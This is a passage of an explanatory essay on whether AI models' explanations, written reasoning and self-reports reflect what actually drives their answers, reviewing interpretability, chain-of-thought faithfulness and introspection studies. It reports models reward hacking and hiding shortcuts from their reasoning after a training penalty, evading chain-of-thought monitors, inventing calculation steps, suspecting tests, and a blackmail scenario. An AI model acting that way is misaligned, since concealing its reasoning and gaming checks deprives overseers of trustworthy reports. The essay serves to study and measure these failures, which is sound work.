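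The original description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations, but only 56 to 64 per cent of those against subtly falsified descriptions, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Against descriptions with a single false claim, it won 60.2 per cent, based on 35 conversations, and the margin of error includes 50 per cent. The reconstructor could therefore match a description to its conversation, but could barely distinguish a true description from a slightly false one.

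The geometry helps to explain this. The rebuilt activation was already about 22 degrees away from the real one, and changing one word moved it by about 1.6 degrees. That movement was mostly neither towards the real activation nor away from it, so a false claim increased the error by only 0.06 degrees on average. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, so the score penalised rewording a true description more than making one of its claims false.

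This test should favour the tool, because the judge was the reconstructor, which was trained with the verbaliser, and Denamganaï compared the reconstructor's output with the real activation. But he also assumed that the original descriptions were true. Lek and colleagues found that the text did not support about 93 per cent of the claims from a released autoencoder for the same model. If "trademark" was already wrong, changing it to "copyright" would replace one false claim with another, and the reconstructor would have no basis for favouring the original. The result may therefore understate how well a reconstructor can distinguish true claims from false ones. The test also covered only claims about the text, not claims about what a model is planning.

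A more direct way to test whether the descriptions explain behaviour is to see if they help people or machines predict what would change it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of odd responses from language models and edited the prompts to find what caused them. In 26 of 30 attempts, for example, Gemma misreported the range of numbers a piece of code could produce. When the researchers renamed two of the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts.

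They then gave another language model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it whether the edit would change the behaviour. The model did no better when it could also read an autoencoder's descriptions of the activations. Three of the researchers had helped introduce the autoencoders, so the team had no obvious reason to want this result. The descriptions usually mentioned both the thing being edited and the behaviour, but when the edit did change the behaviour, they explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

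Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions of a model's activations could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance improved early in training, but then neither further training nor their changes to the method improved it. They suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. An activation records the model's state during one run, but a causal explanation also has to be right about runs that never happened. A description can correctly state that the model detected a hint and still leave open whether it would have given the same answer without the hint.

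### Checking the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and treating them as hypotheses to test by other means. They did this in a case where they had rigged Opus 4.6's calculator to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then gone back to that answer. An attribution graph, the kind of diagram used to study Haiku's addition, supported this account.

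The same approach would work for many ordinary decisions. If a bank's language model refused an applicant and the descriptions kept mentioning her debts, the bank could check those descriptions by changing the debt figure and rerunning her application.

Šekrst and Geld object that this advice is least useful where people most need the tool. For instance, Anthropic wants to know whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test. In one test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. It declined and mentioned no suspicion in its written reasoning, but a description of its activations contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Researchers cannot check this description by looking up what the model believed.

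Researchers can look for indirect evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions suggesting the model suspected a test were more common in tests than in real use. These descriptions became more common when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards a state associated with being tested, and tended to become less common when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern even if the model had no belief about being tested. False alarms in real use give this reply some support. Descriptions of 2 out of 50 real programming sessions contained apparent signs of suspicion, and in both sessions the user was designing tests for AI models.

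Researchers can also test the tool on a model whose hidden motive they already know. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in the system that scored its replies, and to hide that it was doing so. AI auditors then tried to discover this motive without seeing the training data. Those with an autoencoder succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for those without one. This shows that the descriptions can reveal something a model conceals, though most of the audits still failed. It is uncertain how far the result applies to a motive that nobody deliberately trained into the model, because an auditor would then have no known answer to check against.

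Šekrst and Geld propose separating identifying claims from characterising ones and testing a sample of the characterising claims. A researcher would edit one claim, such as "the model is softening bad news", and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support that claim. If it does, she can push the model in the corresponding direction and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies.

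She could do this even with a model whose motives nobody knows, so some independent tests are possible even in the hardest cases. Suppose she changed "this is a test" to "this is real", and the model then attempted blackmail. She would have shown that the state affected its behaviour, which is important for safety, but she still wouldn't know whether the state was a belief about being tested or a reaction to an unrealistic story. To distinguish the two, she could try a genuine request that reads like an invented one. But a model might sincerely mistake that request for a test, so the result could still be ambiguous.

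## Whether a model's written reasoning shows what decided its answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is much easier to read than a set of activations. If the bank used such a model, a loan officer could read several paragraphs about the applicant's income and debts that ended in "refuse". The text comes before the answer, so it isn't post-hoc in the way that Haiku's account of its addition was. But something else may have settled the answer before the model began writing, and the text would then only justify it.

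### Planting a hint in an exam question

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning shows what decided its answer by asking the same multiple-choice exam question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model answers B without the hint and C with it, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model mentions the hint in its second chain of thought. As in the choice-blindness experiments, they have evidence about what caused the choice that doesn't depend on the explanation.

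Suppose 200 answers out of 1,000 switch to the hinted option, and the chain of thought mentions the hint in 50 of those cases, a rate of 25 per cent. Some of the switches may be chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. If about 20 answers also switched to each of the wrong options that weren't hinted at, then about 20 of the 200 would probably have switched without the hint, and a fairer rate is 50 out of 180, or 28 per cent.

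Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed arguments for it that never mentioned the pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that planted cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 per cent on a suite of tasks.

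Yanda Chen and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 on reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent. James Chua and Owain Evans found a rate of 59 per cent for R1 and 7 per cent for DeepSeek V3, which lacks the reasoning training. The training seems to help, but the difference between the two R1 figures suggests that the rate depends a good deal on which hints and questions researchers use.

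A low rate is evidence that a model's explanations leave out something important. A high rate is less informative because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a model could mention every hint and still omit other causes or write steps that had no effect on the answer.

The test has also become hard to run on newer models, because they seldom follow the hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 had begun to ignore them reliably, and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5, acknowledging that it had no workable replacement. If only three answers in 1,000 switch, there are too few cases to judge. The newer models' reasoning isn't necessarily more faithful, because a model may ignore a professor's supposed opinion and still respond to a cue that researchers didn't think to plant.

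### Asking a question both ways round

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for influences of that kind. They asked models whether Lota, in Chile, has a larger area than Buffalo, New York, and separately whether Buffalo has the larger area. One answer should be yes and the other no, but models sometimes said yes to both or no to both, and justified each answer.

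To exclude random slips, the researchers asked each model every question ten times. They counted a pair only if the model's accuracy was at least 50 percentage points higher on one question than on its reverse, and if it leaned the same way on similar questions. In the final version of the paper, Arcuschin and colleagues report that 13 per cent of pairs met this standard for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The figure was 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on.

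In one of the rare cases involving Claude, it was asked yes-or-no questions about which of two films had come out first. It said yes 25 times out of 25 to one version of the question and 23 times out of 25 to the reverse. Claude did not know one film's release date, and the dates it gave varied in a way that supported "yes". Other models changed their standards instead. They measured a city by its official boundaries when arguing that it was the smaller of two, and by a wider area when arguing that it was the larger.

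Arcuschin and colleagues think that a bias towards "yes" or "no" determines the answer and the model then produces facts to fit it. They acknowledge that the wording might instead affect which facts the model recalls, and that these facts might then lead to the answer. In that case the chain of thought would be faithful, though its facts were wrong. They prefer the first account partly because they could detect some of the bias in the model's activations before the reasoning began. That is a correlation, like the one between activity in LIP and a monkey's choices. Altering those activations to see whether the answers changed would be a stronger test.

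Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out three-quarters of the hints but contradicted itself on only one pair in 2,500. The rates differ partly because they have different denominators. Chen and colleagues counted only answers that a hint had changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair they asked about, including the many where no bias was strong enough to affect the answers. A model can also be consistent for reasons it never states, just as an officer who refused every applicant with a foreign accent would be consistent even if he never mentioned accents.

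### Three traced calculations

Lindsey and colleagues examined the computation behind written reasoning in three cases, using the same kind of attribution graph as for Haiku's addition. In one, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a longer problem. It wrote 0.8, and the graph showed that it had actually computed this, using features for the square root of 64.

In another problem, the model needed the cosine of a large number, which it had no practical way to compute. It gave a figure and wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, and the source of the figure remained unexplained.

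In the remaining case, Haiku again needed a cosine, this time to multiply by 5, and the user said they had already got 4 as the final answer. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. According to the graph, it had chosen 0.8 by working backward from the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5, since 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. The text presents 4 as the result of the calculation and doesn't disclose that Haiku chose the cosine to produce it.

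A reader could check the cosine with a calculator and find that it was wrong, but couldn't tell from the text where the value came from. The three examples were chosen as illustrations and all come from one small model, so we can't use them to estimate how common each kind of reasoning is. They do show that the same model can write faithful steps for one problem and invent them for another that looks much the same.

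### When a model needs its written steps

Whether the written reasoning matters to the answer depends partly on how hard the problem is. A language model normally passes each token through its layers only once, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can carry out before producing the next token. If a problem needs more steps, the model has to write down an intermediate result and use it on the next pass.

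Suppose a model has 40 layers and must follow a chain of clues one link at a time, using two layers for each link. It can follow at most 20 links before it writes something. To follow 30 links, it has to write down at least one intermediate result, and its answer will depend on that result. But it can follow a chain of five links without writing anything, so any steps it does write may contribute nothing to the answer.

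This makes it harder for a model to keep complicated reasoning out of its text. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, summarises evidence that Google's model of that name can often evade a monitor that reads its chain of thought, but that doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

However, a model may need to write out text to solve a problem without relying on what the text says. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Jacob Pfau and colleagues in which adding rows of dots let models solve problems they had previously failed. The dots are all alike, so they carry no intermediate results, but each one gives the model another set of activations to compute with. In other work, models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. So if a model does better when it writes a chain of thought, the steps in the text may not be the reason.

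Some of the written reasoning also comes too late to have produced the answer. The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* describes research at ByteDance on a standard set of maths problems. In more than half of the problems the models got right, the correct solution appeared well before the end of the chain of thought. In one case it appeared after 500 tokens, and another 452 tokens of checking and rephrasing followed. The checking might still have changed the answer if it had turned up a mistake.

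To test whether a written step matters, researchers can delete or alter it and let the model continue. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model wrote "144 = 12 × 12" while explaining that the square root of 144 is 12, and it still answered 12 when researchers deleted that line. This result is open to the same objection as the experiments that silenced LIP, because the model may use the written step when it is there and recall the answer from memory when it isn't. Altered text can also be unlike anything the model would write, so a changed answer may only be a reaction to the unfamiliar text.

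In some systems, the words and the action come from different parts of the network. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 is a driving model that takes in camera images, plans a path for the car and writes a reason for that path. Mayumu, Deng and Mukala ran it 300 times on 100 recorded scenes for *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (2026). In 37.9 per cent of the cases where it wrote that it would stop, its planned path kept the car moving.

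Mayumu and colleagues then blurred the front camera's images and covered a tenth of each one. In 14.3 per cent of these runs, the path changed but the stated reason stayed the same. This result is harder to interpret than the failures to stop because the model is partly random. In 88 of the 100 scenes, its reasons varied between runs even with unaltered images, so chance may also account for some of the changes in the path. The failures to stop are more worrying for a passenger, and that finding doesn't depend on comparing runs.

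The newest general-purpose models seem to rely less on written reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by October 2026. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models, and that Astra could do many more tasks without a chain of thought. Google said that Gemini 4 Argon was also harder to monitor than its predecessors, but that its reasoning was still legible and informative.

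Press reports suggested that Astra runs its layers in a loop, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. In the example above, running the 40 layers three times for each token would raise the limit from 20 links to 60, so the model could solve the 30-link problem without writing anything down.

Davies and Bearman recommend that companies publish five measurements, including faithfulness scores. No company publishes all five, though each has appeared in at least one company's reports. Most of the published results come from private tests that outsiders can't repeat, so it is hard to say which company's models have the most faithful reasoning.

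### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can also change what a model writes without changing what it does. Developers often reward a model for code that passes a set of tests, and the model may learn shortcuts, such as special-casing the tests instead of solving the problem. An obvious remedy is to deduct points for shortcuts. Suppose a pass earns 10 points, an honest attempt passes half the time, a shortcut always passes, and the penalty is 8 points. If the penalty depends on what the model writes in its reasoning, the average rewards are:

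| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 5 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning mentions | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning doesn't mention | 10 |

Training on these rewards would discourage the model from mentioning shortcuts, and encourage it to take them.

Google found something similar in one of its training runs, where a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present it as an example of why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the beginning of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end.

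*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a more detailed passage from the company's longer safety report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. Someone who read only the reasoning would therefore have thought the model was improving. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 shortcuts at the beginning, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent.

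In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts in the other run. But the run was small and not part of any model that Google sells, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Researchers at OpenAI had reported a similar effect in 2025. When they rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, it learned to write such reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

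Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors, but thezvi suspects that indirect pressure may still be making chains of thought harder to monitor. A reader relying on a chain of thought therefore needs to know something about how the developer trained the model, which can't be learned from the text.

### Whether leaving out a cause is unfaithful

Barez and colleagues conclude from evidence of this sort that a chain of thought is not, by itself, an explanation. They require that each step matter to the conclusion, that the conclusion depend on the steps, that the text include every critical cause, and that the reasoning be sound. They acknowledge that sound reasoning is not strictly necessary for faithfulness, since a model may itself reason badly. It would be better to drop that requirement. For example, an officer who truthfully says that he refused an applicant because of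 her accent has given a faithful explanation of a bad decision.

They also worry that other researchers trust these texts too much. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought, and found that 21.7 per cent built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text reflects the model's computation. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did so.

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation is spread over a huge number of activations, so any readable account must omit most of it. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that the hint test marked unfaithful passed other tests of faithfulness. When the researchers allowed more computation for the answers, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90 per cent in some settings, which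 suggests that tight length limits cause many of the omissions.

Letting a model write more does not always help. In an early version of their study, Arcuschin and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often declined to answer for lack of information when its text limit was small. When the limit was much larger, it sometimes invented reasons to answer yes or no.

Zaman and Srivastava's most interesting evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Here the cause is the hint and the intermediate step is the chain of thought. Suppose a model picks C 20 per cent of the time without a hint and 80 per cent of the time with one. A researcher then removes the hint from the question but makes the model continue from a chain of thought it wrote when the hint was there. If the model now picks C 70 per cent of the time,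 50 of the 60 percentage points added by the hint pass through the chain of thought.

They found that a hint can affect the answer through the chain of thought even when the text never mentions the hint. Haiku's second cosine is a plausible example. Haiku writes 0.8 without mentioning the user, but the number carries the user's answer into the next line of the calculation. A chain of thought can therefore help produce an answer and still mislead readers about where that answer came from.

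The tests disagree partly because they measure different things.

| Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Planting a hint | Whether the text mentions one known cause | Causes that nobody planted |
| Reversing the question | Whether the text justifies contradictory answers | A hidden bias that produces consistent answers |
| Deleting or altering steps | Whether the answer depends on the text | Where the content of the steps came from |
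| Causal mediation | How much of a hint's effect passes through the text | Whether a reader could learn about the hint |

Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission alone doesn't make an account false. If a model refuses an applicant mainly because of her debts and slightly because of some other detail, a text that mentions only the debts is incomplete but true. In the exam questions, however, the model would have chosen B without the hint, so the hint is the reason it chose C rather than B. A text that offers only facts about the subject may describe some of the model's steps correctly and still give the wrong reason for that choice.

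The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests may overstate the problem, and they don't expect a chain of thought to describe every internal computation. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. Both groups want researchers to combine several tests, including causal ones.

### Whether explanations help to predict behaviour

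Mayne and colleagues test, without using hints, whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in related cases. Karvonen and colleagues tested descriptions of activations in the same way. Suppose a model's answer is that a patient probably has no heart disease, and its stated reason is her age. An observer might then expect a different answer for a patient of another age, and can check by running the model again.

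Their measure is the share of an observer's errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations help observers predict its answers. They used 18 models and 7,000 pairs of related questions about health, business and ethics, with five other language models as the observers. They measured the gain as the proportional reduction in wrong predictions, so if explanations raise the observers' accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or one-third. Explanations helped for every model tested, and the largest gains were about one-third. Gains were smallest for very small models, but among the rest, larger models did not always do better than medium-sized ones.

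These are averages, and some explanations misled all five observers. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it would not take an active step that caused harm. When the researchers swapped the genders of the people involved, it chose to take such a step. It did not mention gender in either explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same.

The measure tests whether an explanation is right about what would change the output. An explanation can pass without describing the steps inside the model. An observer who believed Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 would still predict its sums correctly, because both methods give the same totals. This is good enough for many purposes. The loan applicant would mostly want to know whether lower debts would have got her the loan, and may not care which activations were involved. But she could not tell from an average gain of a third whether the explanation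 in her own letter was misleading.

An explanation might also help observers simply because any sensible account of the question would. Mayne and colleagues checked this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. Nisbett and Wilson set much the same standard for people, whose reports had to be more accurate than an outsider's guess. The models' own explanations were more useful to observers than the substitutes, even when the substitutes came from stronger models. Mayne and colleagues say this could mean that the models have some access to their own reasoning, or only that they picked up facts about their own habits during training.

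## People and language models given the same test of self-knowledge

When a person or a model explains a decision accurately, it is hard to tell whether the explanation comes from access to their own reasoning or from general knowledge of their habits. Two 2025 studies, both co-authored by the psychologist Adam Morris, gave people and language models nearly the same test. Both asked the people or models how much weight they had given each attribute of the options, then compared the answers with the weights that best fitted their decisions.

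### Inferring attribute weights from choices

Suppose a woman chooses many times between two homes that differ in size, natural light and kitchen quality, each scaled from 0 (the least on offer) to 1 (the most). A common way to model her choices is

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃

Here p is the probability that she picks home A, each d is A's advantage over home B on one attribute, and each w is that attribute's weight. If A is the largest home on offer, B is the smallest, and they are otherwise the same, the right side equals w₁. She picks the larger home in 88 per cent of such pairs, so w₁ is log(0.88/0.12), or about 2. Multiplying by 50 puts the weights on the same scale as her report.

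| Property | Picks the home with more of it | Inferred weight | Times 50 | Her report | An observer's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 88% | 2 | 100 | 60 | 90 |
| Light | 73% | 1 | 50 | 80 | 10 |
| Kitchen | 50% | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 |

The weights also predict how she trades one property against another. If A is larger by half the range but B is brighter by the full range, the sum is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0, and she should pick each home half the time. In real studies, the homes differ on every property at once, so a computer searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most likely.

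The score for her report is its correlation with the inferred weights. Both columns average 50, so the inferred weights lie 50, 0 and −50 from their average, and her report lies 10, 30 and −40 from its own:

r = (50 × 10 + 0 × 30 + 50 × 40) / √(5,000 × 2,600) ≈ 0.69

She scores higher than the observer, whose guess scores 0.50, even though she wrongly believes that light mattered most. A correlation can also miss errors. A report of 20, 15 and 10 would score a perfect 1, even though it attributes influence to the kitchen, which had none.

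Wang (2026) points out in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that several processes, including rules of thumb, can produce the same pattern of choices. A good fit therefore doesn't prove that she decided by adding up weighted properties.

### What people knew about their choices

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people in total. In three of the studies, people made 100 choices between two options with nine properties each. The options were imaginary rental homes in two of these studies and real films in the third, where participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. The researchers told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not tell them they would have to describe it afterwards.

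The reports correlated with the inferred weights at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. When people who relied on a single feature were excluded, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

In the other two studies, each participant watched all the choices of one earlier chooser and earned a bonus for describing that person's attribute weights accurately. The choosers had received no such bonus, yet the observers' average correlation was lower than theirs, by 0.17 for homes (to roughly 0.63) and by 0.25 for films (to roughly 0.32). The choosers therefore passed the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed, because they knew more about their choices than a well-informed outsider could work out.

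This is consistent with the stocking study, where shoppers had no reason to consider the real cause of their choice. Here, a table listed every property that could matter, and people had read it a hundred times. Earlier research on attribute weights had found less self-knowledge, which Morris and colleagues think is partly because that research assumed everyone weighs and adds up all the properties. In their own studies, only 40 per cent of people did.

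The rest took shortcuts. Some relied on one property, some gave equal weight to every property they cared about, and some considered only which option was better on each property, not by how much. People were less good at reporting these methods than at reporting their weights. Only 35 and 36 per cent of those choosing homes, and 47 per cent of those choosing films, described their whole method correctly, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing. They still did somewhat better than the observers.

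The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, they predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the weights. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher, and senior academics were the least accurate, at 0.32. Their prediction for the choice method, 36 per cent, was almost exactly right.

Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about self-understanding did not predict who would be accurate. A bank therefore couldn't identify its most reliable officers by asking how self-aware they are.

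The choosers' advantage might not come from introspection. Someone who already knew that she hated small homes could report this without having noticed anything about the 100 choices. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, because people with more experience choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled their chooser in traits such as age and background did no better than other observers. But the second check is weak, because two people of the same age and background can have quite different ideas about themselves.

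The results also do not extend easily to every decision. Few real-life choices are presented in a table, and the researchers warn that people may prefer not to know about their social biases, or not to admit them.

### The same test for language models

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) adapted the design for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom always faced one type of decision. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character's options had five attributes, and a computer drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers then trained each model on examples of 50 choices per character, which never included the weights.

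On new pairs of options, both models chose much as the characters should. The attribute weights inferred from their choices had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the random weights. In separate conversations, where the models could not see their earlier choices, the researchers asked them to consider a decision as a character such as Macbeth and report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. These reports had correlations of 0.54 (GPT-4o) and 0.50 (GPT-4o-mini) with the weights the models were using.

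A model might have reported its weights accurately by guessing what most people want from a condo, especially if the training had not completely replaced its ordinary preferences. To check, the researchers asked the same questions of versions of the models without the training. The reports from these versions correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with the trained models' weights, so common sense explains very little of the result.

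The researchers then trained the models to report the weights. They supplied the correct weights for half of the characters and tested the models on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

Finally, they tested whether this training helped with preferences that nobody had implanted. They introduced 100 new characters and let the models choose freely for them, such as picking a breakfast cereal for Jean Valjean. Training in self-report raised the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned something more general than the preferences of the first 100 characters. But the models could guess their preferences from common sense more easily here than with the implanted preferences, because both their choices and their reports could follow ordinary ideas about cereal. The training used random weights,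 so it can't have taught the models what people like, though it may have taught them to use the scale better.

### Why the two sets of scores cannot be ranked

Plunkett and colleagues describe the trained models' accuracy as similar to people's. The numbers are close, but they measure different things.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Properties per option | Nine | Five |
| Source of the preferences | Their own | Random, learned from examples |
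| Memory of the choices | They had just made 100 | No choices in the conversation |
| Practice at reporting | None | None at first, then training |
| Correlation | One per person, then averaged | One across 500 properties |
| Comparison group | Paid observers who saw every choice | Untrained models that saw none |

Some of these differences favour people, who could remember picking the larger home again and again, while the models had no earlier choices to recall. Others favour the models, because the researchers eventually trained them on the test task itself.

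The difference in comparison groups affects the conclusion most. People did better than outsiders who had seen all the evidence, while the models did better than outsiders who had seen none of it. The models' result therefore shows only that their reports contained more than common sense. Anyone allowed to question the trained models could work out their weights from their choices, as the researchers did.

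### Predicting oneself

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first one's behaviour. If the first model were only generalising from those facts, the second should predict it equally well. But the Llama 70B model predicted itself about 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it. The method failed on more complex tasks.

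The advantage may come from self-simulation. Suppose someone asks a model whether its answer to a riddle would begin with a vowel. The model could work out the answer internally and check the first letter. An outsider can't do this, but self-simulation doesn't reveal why the model would give that answer.

Other apparent successes can be matched by an outsider with the same evidence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a model that wrote a sentence and could then identify its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. A different model that read the sentence could identify the temperature just as well. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reports a different kind of failure, in which a model's stated judgements about sentences, such as whether they were grammatical, matched the probabilities it assigned to those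 sentences no better than they matched the probabilities that similar models assigned.

### Planting a thought

A more direct test is to change something inside a model and see whether its report changes too. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations when a prompt mentioned a word such as "dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added that difference to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

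At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the right concept on about 20 per cent of trials. It never reported one in 100 trials without an injection. A success counted only if the model reported noticing something before it wrote the word, so it could not have inferred the injection from reading that word. The injections also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

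Most attempts failed. In one, with "ocean" injected, the model denied noticing a thought but added that the ocean remained calm. When the injection was too strong, the model wrote about the concept without recognising that anything was wrong. Lindsey warns that even in successful trials, the model's descriptions of how the thought felt may be confabulated.

Another of his experiments resembles the choice-blindness studies. He inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. But when he also injected "bread" into the model's activations from just before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not just on whether the word suited the conversation.

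Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the first experiment shows awareness of an injected thought, because a model might detect only that something is unusual. They couldn't alter Claude's activations, so they used open models, two of which (Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B) behaved much as Claude had. They then added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Both models often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

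A model could detect that something is unusual without identifying the concept involved, and still name the right one, because having "dust" in its activations already inclines it to write about dust. Lindsey's results show that an internal state caused the report, which the stocking study did not show for its shoppers' explanations. But they don't show that Claude could report an ordinary reason for a decision this way.

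Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for caution in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They altered a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked it which one. The model, OLMo 3 32B, was right 89.6 per cent of the time when they made the change at the first layer, but only 37.7 per cent when they made it six layers later. Guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time. They also trained a simple formula to find the altered sentence from the model's activations. It was right 99.1 per cent of the time, and it beat guessing even on an untrained version of the network, with random parameters. The alteration evidently leaves a trace that is easy to detect, so a model can pass this test without any general ability to examine its own computation.

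### Access to a process or a learned self-description

Plunkett and colleagues say they don't know whether their models introspected. Training a model to choose low ceilings for Macbeth may also have taught it to say that Macbeth wants low ceilings. The model's report would then be accurate, but it would come from a stored description rather than from the process behind the choice.

The researchers trained the models to have new preferences, and the models' reports changed accordingly. But this intervention adjusted a great many parameters at once, so it could have changed the reports separately from the preferences.

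Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for such a route in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeating the preference training on Qwen3 models of five sizes. At an early stage, the largest model's choices correlated with the target weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After three times as much training, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its preferences. Learning a preference therefore did not automatically enable the model to describe it accurately. The smaller models learned to choose well but never learned to report well, and two of them tended to report the opposite of the truth, which the researchers could not explain.

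They then used the early and late versions of the large model to compare inaccurate reporters with accurate ones. For each of 32 new characters, they trained a small set of extra parameters on top of each version and estimated how much each part of that set contributed to choosing and to reporting. Choosing and reporting shared more of the same parts in the accurate reporters, with an average similarity of 0.34, than in the inaccurate ones, with an average of 0.08.

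To check these estimates, the researchers switched off all but the parts that mattered most for one task, then tested the model on the other. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. This is good evidence that their choices and reports had shared causes.

The method distinguishes groups of models better than individual models, because the groups' scores overlap. Some models that reported accurately had low similarity. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model may be a "correct confabulator", one whose report is true but does not come from whatever drives its choices.

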